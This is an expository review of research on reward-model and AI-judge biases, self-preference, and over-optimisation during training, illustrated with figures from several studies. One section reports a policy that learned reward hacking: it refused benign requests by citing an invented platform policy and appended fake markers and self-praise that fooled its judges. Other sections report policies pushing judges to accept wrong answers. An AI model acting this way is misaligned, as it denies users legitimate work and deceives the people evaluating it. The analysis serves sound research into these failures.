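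One likely reason the bias persists is that few preference pairs bear on questions like this. The Bradley–Terry loss adjusts scores based only on differences between the paired answers. If almost no pair compares an answer about freedom with an equally good one about love, training does little to change the preference the reward model inherited from the base model.

It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary responses. Single words are a narrow test, although the earlier study found similar patterns in optimised two-token and nine-token replies. Christian and colleagues measured reward scores, not the behaviour of policies trained on them. The two kinds of reward model might well differ in how they score a condolence letter that dwells on family and one that praises the dead man's achievements, but that is an extrapolation from the word lists.

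### What the labels teach about style

Labellers prefer some responses for their substance and others for their style, and a preference label doesn't show which. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five surface features that language models tend to overuse: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness.

Ordinary pairs of responses differ in too many ways, so the researchers built counterfactual pairs, which differ mainly in one feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite a response to add the feature. For example, it turned a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Because rewriting can also change a response in unintended ways, they then had GPT-4o rewrite the altered version to remove the feature, and compared the two rewritten versions. Any general effect of rewriting should be present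 in both.

For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority verdict served as the reference. The researchers compared it with the verdicts of four reward models trained on the Skywork data and of three AI judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. The reward models did worse than chance on jargon and vagueness, where they conflicted with the majority in more than 50% of comparisons.

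Some of that conflict would remain with any judge, because people disagree with one another. The scoring rule also counts a human tie as a vote against the altered response, so a model that picks the altered response is marked wrong even when people saw no difference.

A strong preference for a feature is not always an error. The reward models chose the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time, the highest rate for any feature the paper singles out. But people liked the lists about as much, and the models' rate of conflict with people was lowest for this feature, at around 15%. A developer who considers excessive lists a fault can't put all the blame on the reward model, because it had learned a human preference quite accurately.

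The reward models often disagreed with people about which individual responses to prefer when flattery was involved, even though they chose the flattering response only slightly less often overall. They disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs, while two judges choosing at random would disagree on 50%. The AI judges had a clearer bias, choosing the flattering response roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

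### How a slight preference becomes a fixed choice

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 response pairs from the Skywork data. Annotators chose the response with list formatting 65.5% of the time when the other had none, but in pairs where only one response used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, hardly more than chance. The researchers conclude that reward models may amplify subtle patterns in the labels into much stronger preferences.

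Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this can happen even when a reward model learns the pattern exactly. If jargon is the only difference the model can detect between the responses in such pairs, its training loss is lowest when its predicted probability matches the 54.4% in the data. That requires a bonus for jargon of ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18 points. The same calculation for lists gives 0.64 points.

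A bonus of 0.18 is small, and a clearly better response would outweigh it. But if two responses are otherwise equally good, the one with jargon always gets the higher score, even though annotators chose it only 54 times in 100. Optimising against this score would therefore favour jargon on every prompt where it doesn't make the response worse in other ways.

The direction of the preference can also be wrong. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences on the counterfactual pairs and at −0.12 with people's. People favoured jargon less in these isolated pairs than the training labels implied. One explanation is that jargon often accompanies real expertise in ordinary data, and annotators rewarded the expertise. The reward model may have learned to reward both, and so continued to reward jargon when the researchers removed the expertise.

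### Surface features across reward models and judges

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 generative judges with seven scalar reward models on a wider set of biases. It distinguishes bias from error. A judge that misses a false claim because it lacks the relevant knowledge has made an error, but it is biased if it prefers the same claim once a citation is added.

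The researchers started from pairs of responses that people had labelled. For stylistic biases, they had a model add the feature to the worse response and reduce it in the better one. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked that the better response was still better, and they discarded the pairs that failed. They measured how many of a judge's originally correct verdicts became wrong after the change.

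Overall, the judges reversed between 10.2% and 42.4% of their correct verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed the smallest share, and Prometheus-7B-V2.0, a small model trained specifically to judge, reversed the largest. Length was among the most persistent problems. Making the worse response relatively longer reversed 11.2% of Claude's correct verdicts and 73.8% of those from Auto-J-13B, another specialised judge. Attractive formatting reversed between 12.2% and 61.9% of correct verdicts.

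These percentages include only verdicts that went from correct to wrong, as 384 of Claude's did. The changes also corrected 291 of its wrong verdicts, so the net loss was 93 correct verdicts out of 4,504, or about 2%. The much older GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 1,087 correct verdicts and gained 118, a net loss of 969.

Two of the reward models, both built on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, were about equally accurate on the unaltered pairs (83.0% and 83.1%), but the changes reversed 11.4% of the correct verdicts from one and 23.3% from the other. The more robust model came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose developers used larger and more carefully filtered preference data. The training recipes also differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a reward model's stylistic biases depend heavily on its preference data, even when the base model is much the same. It also means that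 accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't show how biased a reward model is.

Zhou and colleagues report larger effects for race and gender in the scalar models than in the AI judges. They opened the better response with a statement such as "I am black" and left the other unchanged. This reversed 55.0% of the correct verdicts from one reward model and between 18% and 43% from the other six. However, an irrelevant personal statement could lower a response's score whatever identity it named. Separating that effect from racial or gender bias would require a neutral control, such as "I am left-handed".

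### Whose opinions reward models match

Labellers have opinions as well as tastes in style, and many questions people ask an assistant have no agreed answer. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with groups of survey respondents. Its main source, OpinionQA, contains Americans' answers to 493 Pew Research Center survey questions, broken down by 60 demographic groups.

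Elle paired each survey question with each of its possible answers and recorded every reward model's score for each pair. Elle then used softmax to turn the scores into shares, like the shares of a population choosing each answer, and measured the distance between these shares and each group's actual answers. An alignment score of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and 0 means they are as far apart as possible.

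How closely a reward model matched people depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, PRISM, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. But the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. Prompting a reward model to adopt a particular group's perspective didn't remove these differences.

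The method makes the results hard to interpret, because softmax depends on the scale of the scores. Two answers that score 0.2 and 0.1 get shares of 52% and 48%, while answers that score 2 and 1 get 73% and 27%, although the ranking is the same. A model whose scores barely differ will therefore produce nearly even shares and match the groups whose opinions are most evenly divided. This could account for part of the agreement among the seven models, so the rankings are weaker evidence that the models favor the views of Southerners or low earners than they appear.

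Which answer scores highest doesn't depend on the scale of a reward model's scores. Elle used the top-scoring answer to test for stereotypes, with questions such as whether a Christian or a Muslim probably planted a bomb. Some versions gave no evidence either way, and in others the Christian confessed. The reward models showed social biases, which differed between models, so a developer who switches reward models may exchange one set of stereotypes for another.

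### Self-preference and deserved preference

AI judges often choose their own responses over those of other models. This could be bias, but a strong model may also have written the better response. Counting how often a judge chooses its own responses can't show which explanation is right.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the Bradley–Terry formula to separate a judge's bias towards its own responses from real differences in quality. If δ is the real difference in quality between the judge's response and the competing response, and b is the judge's bias, the probability that the judge chooses its own response is sigmoid(δ + b). Without the bias, the probability would be sigmoid(δ). Self-preference is the difference between these probabilities, averaged over many prompts.

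Nobody can observe δ directly, so Chen and colleagues used the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as their reference judgment. When responses from Qwen2.5-72B were compared with those from Llama-3.1-70B, the reference judges gave Qwen 54.5% of the wins. Qwen gave itself 52.3%, so by that standard it under-rated itself. Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, and a comparison with Llama's verdict alone would make Qwen look slightly biased toward itself.

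The smallest models appeared to be the most biased. Qwen2.5-0.5B gave itself 41.7 percentage points more wins against Llama-3.1-70B than the reference judges did, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models judge more fairly, but the gap could also arise because small models are poor judges. A model that picks at random will award itself about half the wins. If the reference judges award it only 5%, the measure will show about 45 points of self-preference even though the model doesn't favor its own answers.

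The reference judges are themselves only moderately reliable. On 100 comparisons between two Llama models, the judges agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. The overall win rates were still close, at 66% and 63%, because opposite mistakes largely cancelled out.

Self-preference seems to be partly a preference for a familiar style. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' responses in the same "attractive" style and repeated the comparison. Llama-3.1-8B's excess preference for its own responses fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. The remaining preference may come from the content, or from traces of the original style left after rewriting.

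### Judges that under-rate themselves

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) controls for quality by comparing only responses that are about equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 models to 100 prompts, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points out of 10. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from the others. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, and its choice counted only if it was the same both times.

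As a baseline, they subtracted how often the judge chose a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own. The table shows six of the 20 judges.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 |
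| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.7% | 10.8% | −10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant difference, so a developer can't assume that a judge will favour its own answers.

The count of nine should be read with caution. Four of those judges had baselines below 11%, meaning that most of their verdicts changed when the answers swapped places, so their main fault was sensitivity to order. Llama-3.2-3B appears perfectly neutral only because it almost never gave the same verdict twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a much clearer case because its verdicts were usually stable and still went against its own answers.

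The baseline probably doesn't remove the judge's general style preferences, though Yang and colleagues say it does. In a comparison between two other models' answers, either answer can be the designated one, so the baseline comes to about half the share of stable verdicts, whatever style the judge favours. A judge that writes lists and favours them would choose its own answer more often without raising the baseline. The difference therefore combines favouritism towards the judge's own answers with a general preference for features that its writing happens to have. Both reward text that resembles the judge's, so they have the same effect on a policy trained on the verdicts.

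The equal-quality pairs are also only approximately equal. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, twice the margin within which two answers counted as equal. On deliberately difficult pairs, human experts agreed with the automatic classification as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time.

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a different method and also found bias in both directions. It compared the rating each judge gave its own answers with the average rating from the other judges. On a set of difficult user prompts, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below the others' average for GPT-4o to 90% above it for glm-4-flash. This comparison measures disagreement among judges, not accuracy. If the other judges all overvalued GPT-4o's style, its lower rating of its own answers could be the accurate one.

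### Preference leakage between related models

In practice, an AI judge grades a related model more often than it grades itself. A developer might have a large model write thousands of responses, train a smaller student model on them, and then use the large model to judge the student. If the judge scores its own style higher and the student has learned that style, the student gains an advantage unrelated to quality. Li and colleagues (2025) call this preference leakage. It can also arise between models of the same family.

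A fair test of whether a teacher model favors students trained on its own responses requires two teachers. Suppose one copy of a base model trains on teacher A's responses and another copy trains on teacher B's, and each teacher then compares the two students' responses. If A prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons and B prefers that same student in 45%, a difference in quality can't explain the 15-point gap, because both teachers judged the same responses. A third, unrelated judge would still be needed to show how much of the gap comes from each teacher.

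Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations and had each model judge its own answers against the other's. The two models favored their own answers more than the reference judges did, by 2.1 and 1.1 points. For the versions that Meta and Alibaba had tuned with their own data, the gaps were 6.1 and 7.6 points. Sharing training data apparently reduced this self-preference by making the models' answers or judging criteria more alike. If so, a judge should favor a student model that shares its training data over one that doesn't, though the experiment didn't test this.

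Researchers who study self-preference try to avoid using reference judges from the same family as the models they test, since a judge that favours its own family would distort the measurement. Chen and colleagues chose models of different types from their reference judges, and Yang and colleagues say they excluded the reference judges' families. Yet both teams tested Google's Gemma models with a version of Google's Gemini among the reference judges. If Gemini overrates Gemma's answers, the teams would have mistaken some of Gemma's self-preference for deserved preference, and their published figures for it would be too low.

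## How training magnifies errors in a score

The effect that a small scoring bias has on a policy depends on how far training lets the policy move from its starting model. In one idealised case, a formula gives the exact size of this effect.

### From a small bonus to a dominant habit

Developers usually measure this movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response the trained policy writes, they take the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become, and they average over responses. The unit is the nat, and zero means that nothing has changed. Training with a penalty on this movement maximises

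average score − λ × KL divergence

where λ is the price of each nat. The best policy under this objective is a standard result, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, take as their starting point:

π(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(r(y)/λ)

Here π0(y) is the starting model's probability of writing response y, r(y) is the score, and ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one.

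The formula follows from balancing the score against the penalty. Suppose training moves a small amount of probability from letter B to letter A. The average score changes in proportion to r(A) − r(B), and the penalty changes in proportion to λ[log(π(A)/π0(A)) − log(π(B)/π0(B))]. At the optimum these changes must be equal, because otherwise another small shift could increase the score minus the penalty. So the logarithm of the factor by which each letter's probability changes equals its score divided by λ, plus a constant shared by all letters.

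Suppose that 10% of the starting model's condolence letters end with a proverb, and that the reward model gives those letters an undeserved bonus of 0.2. With λ at 0.05, the bonus divided by λ is 4, so the odds of a proverb rise by a factor of e^4, or about 55. The odds go from 1:9 to about 6:1, which means 86% of the letters now end with a proverb. The penalty doesn't prevent this because the policy's move of 1.58 nats subtracts only 0.08 points, while its average score rises by 0.15 points.

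| λ | Odds of a proverb rise by a factor of | Share of letters with a proverb |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.02 | 22,000 | over 99.9% |

This assumes that letters with and without a proverb otherwise get the same spread of scores, and that training reaches the optimum. If letters with proverbs also had a fault that lowered each one's score by 0.2 points, the two effects would cancel and the share would stay at 10%. Real training runs also tend to stop before the optimum.

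With λ at 0.05, even the bonus of about 0.18 for jargon implied by the Skywork labels would raise the share of responses containing jargon from 10% to about 80%.

Lamparth and colleagues also point out that multiplying every score by a number has the same effect as dividing λ by that number. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically, and so do equally well on a test that counts correct rankings, but still train different policies because one model's scores are more spread out.

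### The rise and fall of real quality

The formula describes where training ends up, but not whether responses improve along the way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of responses and always labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair the winner. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, optimised a policy against a proxy, and tracked the gold score.

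The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the gold score's change well, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α governs the early improvement, β governs how strongly errors pull the score back down, and both depend on the proxy. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it doesn't have to be estimated. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would peak at d = 2, which takes about 150 responses per prompt, and the gain would be gone by d = 4. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

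They distinguish two main causes, the first of which is noise. If a proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise of the same variance, and both follow bell curves, on average only half of any gain in the proxy score carries over to the gold score. This kind of noise slows improvement but can't reverse it. They attribute the reversal mostly to the second cause, which is that the policy's responses drift away from the ones the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained on answers where longer meant better will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

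Larger proxies were more robust to optimization, as were proxies trained on more data, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A KL penalty made the policy stop earlier, but at any given distance from the starting model the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and cautioned that the curves might not hold for policies that could.

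### What later experiments confirmed and changed

Over-optimisation also occurs in direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold model and found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted the results of DPO and related methods, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for length in the training objective didn't reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

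Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, they prove that the average gain can't exceed

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Moving the policy further from its starting point can help as long as K, the KL divergence that the developer allows, is less than ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to any one prompt. Beyond that limit, the data can't support more improvement, and the policy risks exploiting the proxy's errors. With 300,000 comparisons that are all relevant to every prompt, the limit is about 13 nats. If only one response in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt, the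 limit is about 6 nats.

They tested the effect of the amount of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score the policy reached grew roughly in line with the square root of log M. This growth is very slow, since doubling M from 300,000 to 600,000 would increase the square root of log M by less than 3%. For the smallest proxy, log M itself fitted about as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form.

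The same pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed a third of the labels. They didn't test systematic errors, and the gold model supplied both the training labels and the final scores. With a biased labeller, the policy would presumably improve at the same slow rate by the labeller's standard, but not necessarily by anyone else's. The experiments also used best-of-n sampling and reweighted stored responses instead of training a policy.

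Mathematics problems, which a program can check, allow a test without a gold model. In Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, two small policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters trained on grade-school problems. The reward was an AI judge's confidence that the answer was correct, and the judge saw the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, and it often fell. Four of the pairings show the range after 150 steps:

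| Policy | Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

The wrong answers accepted as correct were mostly fluent. In one that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

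Real quality improves at first in Gao and colleagues' curves, but Wang's runs show almost no such improvement. The judges accepted many wrong answers from the start, and training mostly led the policies to produce more of them. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the training recipe could improve it. The smaller policy made no clear gain even then. Its failure to improve may therefore have nothing to do with the judges, although they surely contributed to its drop to 9%.

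An optimiser can exploit a faulty score without changing any model's parameters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of an AI judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The system kept whichever version produced ratings closest to the reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, so the judge gave no ratings and the software filled in a 3 for each missing one. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's earlier ratings had been. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty rubric.

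### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of responses. During training, however, the judge grades the policy's responses, which change as the policy learns. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used creative writing to test whether the more accurate judge also provides better rewards.

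The researchers began with pairs of human-written stories from Reddit, counting the story with more votes as the better one. They trained a gold judge from Qwen3-32B on 21,000 of these pairs to give its verdict without written reasoning. It agreed with the votes on 79% of the pairs held out from training. The gold judge then relabelled about 21,800 pairs, and the researchers used these labels to train two kinds of smaller judges: answer-only judges, which state the verdict directly as the gold judge does, and thinking judges, which write out their reasoning first.

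At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the thinking judges' verdicts on fixed pairs of stories matched the gold judge's more often. The researchers then used each judge to train a policy with an online version of DPO. The policy wrote two new stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the researchers discarded most pairs with conflicting verdicts. Every ten training steps, they saved sample stories for the gold judge to compare, and they converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

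The ranking of the two kinds of judge mostly reversed. The policy trained with an answer-only judge reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings.

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead at peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
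| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals reflect only the uncertainty in the stored comparisons, not how much the results would vary if the researchers retrained everything. The policies trained by thinking judges also fell further after their peaks, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others.

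Accuracy was also an unreliable predictor of policy quality across versions of the same judge. A 4-billion-parameter thinking judge agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. An untrained thinking judge of the same size, with an accuracy of about 60%, ended with a better policy than its trained counterpart. At step 460, its policy was rated 542, while the trained judge's policy had fallen from 803 to 501.

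One possible explanation is that a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes are random or systematic. Raychev and colleagues also suggest that a thinking judge may learn reasoning that gives the right verdicts on human stories but is unreliable on the policy's. They didn't test either explanation.

The two kinds of judge differed in training as well as in reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse at supplying rewards. The answer-only judges learned by imitating the correct verdicts, and the thinking judges learned by reinforcement learning. The gold judge is also an answer-only Qwen3 model trained by imitation, so the answer-only judges may share its quirks as well as its standards. The gold judge agreed with Reddit votes 79% of the time on stories written by people, but nobody measured its agreement with readers on stories written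 by the policies.

In a follow-up, another judge, Qwen3-235B, compared the two policies' best stories on 40 prompts in each of two settings. The answer-only policy won 42 of the 80 comparisons, which is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 42% to 63%, and so with no difference between the policies. A policy could also earn high gold ratings while writing very uniform stories. In the setting where policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the answer-only policy's best checkpoint opened with the same line.

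Two other results are less troubling for developers. Larger answer-only judges trained better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. The weakest of the tested settings for DPO's restraint on the policy gave the highest gold rating, so loosening that restraint doesn't always lead to over-optimisation within a training run.

### When reasoning judges appear to win

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite. The team, from Meta and Yale, used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model that reasons before it answers, as the gold judge. It scored responses on a scale from 0 to 9 across a broad mix of prompts, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. They then trained three policies on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps, with no KL penalty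 in the main runs.

Training with judges that didn't reason led to typical over-optimisation. Most of the policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges only delayed the collapse, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising along with the training judge's scores.

When the researchers read the responses, they found that the Llama-3.1-8B policy had learned to refuse requests by claiming that they broke a platform policy. After the refusal, the model wrote a marker suggesting that the response had ended, then a note praising the refusal and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. It refused, for example, to write a 350-word essay on habits for success. The researchers inspected more than 100 responses and found this pattern consistently.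 It still fooled gpt-oss-120b after they rewrote that model's instructions specifically to prevent it.

The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and well above Gemini 2.5. Gao and colleagues had expected this active manipulation from stronger systems, but the policy was an 8-billion-parameter model. The policies built on two other models scored much lower on the benchmark, so the outcome depends partly on the starting model.

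The judges' training partly explains the apparent conflict with Raychev and colleagues. The successful reasoning judges had first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues skipped that step and used reinforcement learning alone, much as Raychev and colleagues had, the reasoning judges failed in the same way as the others. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed responses, where 100 is perfect.

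| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' final gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge first | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge first | 89.3 | High |

Neither study found that reinforcement learning alone produced the best judge for training. But judges that don't reason did well in Raychev and colleagues' study and badly in Liu and colleagues'. The most likely reason for this difference is that the best judges in each study were the ones most like its gold judge. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge answered directly, as did their best judges, while Liu and colleagues' best judges copied their gold judge's reasoning. The studies also differed in subject matter, training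 algorithm and length of training, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

A high gold score may mostly mean that the training judge and the gold judge share blind spots as well as standards. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the highest gold scores went to responses that were useless to the user.

Both studies found that accuracy on fixed responses is a poor way to choose between judges of different kinds. It did have some predictive value across Wang's 12 pairings, where judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to let fewer extra wrong answers through afterward (rank correlation −0.69). But most of those judges worked in the same way and differed mainly in size and model family.

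### What happens when developers remove one bias

A developer who notices that a policy has become long-winded may subtract a length penalty from the score, which can expose a different bias. Suppose a reward model gives an undeserved bonus of 0.2 to long responses and 0.1 to responses that sound certain. Half of the starting model's responses are long and hedged, half are short and sound certain, and all are equally good. The long responses score 0.1 higher, so with λ at 0.05 they make up 88% of the trained policy's output. If the developer removes the length bonus, the short responses score 0.1 higher instead, and their share rises from 12% to 88%, although the bonus for certainty hasn't changed.

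Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. To demonstrate it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a Skywork reward model's scores, minus 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 response tokens. They ran each version four times, for 600 steps each.

| | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the policy stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
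| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at the starting model's levels, which suggests that the penalty changed them. The researchers' explanation is that hedging adds words, so a length penalty discourages it.

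The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do damage that the usual checks miss, but weaker evidence that one bias replaced another. The researchers fixed the size of the penalty in advance instead of matching it to the reward model's actual bias, so it may have created a preference for brevity rather than just removing the preference for length. Stated confidence also rose by only 0.04, which hardly seems enough to explain a 15-point loss in accuracy.

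Other biases may also be tied to length. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty might therefore encourage flattery, though flattery didn't change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't rule out substitution. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting policy and are identical in everything such a test could measure, including the true quality of every response in the set. After training on the corrected score, one policy improves without picking up another bias, one improves but picks up another bias, one picks up another bias without improving, and one simply gets worse. The proof doesn't show how often this happens. Telling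 the cases apart requires measuring what the policies write after training with and without the correction.

Such measurements are rare. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases. Twelve reported better policies but not what happened to the other biases, and 13 didn't measure the effect on a policy's real quality. In the remaining five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of them this appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods.

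One of the two retested methods adjusts a reward model's scores to remove their relationship with length. Across five reward models, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when the researchers pooled responses to all prompts. But within individual prompts, where a policy's responses are compared with each other, the four strongest reward models now tended to score shorter responses higher, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias toward longer responses. On mathematics problems, all five still tended to score longer responses higher, and best-of-n accuracy with one of the models fell by 3.6 points.

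## Distinctions that a score leaves out

A biased score pushes the policy towards the wrong responses. Two responses can also receive the same score even though readers would see a clear difference between them.

The formula for the fully trained policy shows how a bias differs from a blind spot. In that formula, two responses with equal scores have the same odds relative to each other as in the starting model. Suppose 10% of the starting model's condolence letters misspell the dead man's name, and the reward model has a blind spot for the mistake. If the mistake is equally common among letters of every score, 10% of the trained policy's letters will also contain it. That percentage would change if a bias led the reward model to score letters with the mistake differently.

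A blind spot does more harm when adding the quality the grader misses reduces one it rewards. Suppose half the letters include a personal memory of the dead man. The grader ignores the memory but scores these letters 0.1 lower because they are longer. With λ at 0.05, the share of letters with a memory drops from 50% to 12%, even though the developer never meant to discourage memories.

Averaging scores over a task label can hide differences between prompts. A grader can also miss differences between responses to the same prompt.

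### How tied scores arise

The condolence-letter rubric gives three points for acknowledging the death and two each for offering help and for avoiding advice. If the judge answers only true or false for each criterion, the total can take six values: 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7. In a group of eight letters, at least two pairs must tie. If two letters both acknowledge the death, one that offers help but gives advice gets the same 5 points as one that does neither. Every letter that meets all three criteria gets 7, whether it is moving or wooden.

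GRPO trains the policy on the differences between scores in a group. If all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Partial ties lose some of the information. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eight responses, six of which score 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0. Of the 28 pairs, 15 tie. The advantages are about 0.47 for each of the six, −0.28 for the seventh and −2.56 for the last. The policy mostly learns to avoid the worst response, and training reinforces the best and the weakest of the six equally.

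Zhang and colleagues tested whether a finer scale helps. In one version, the judge marked each criterion true or false, and in the other it rated each criterion from 0 to 10. On the condolence rubric, such ratings would raise the number of possible totals from six to 69. The researchers trained two small Qwen policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions. The judge was either a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model or the larger GPT-OSS-20B, which makes eight settings. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded each trained policy on two test sets.

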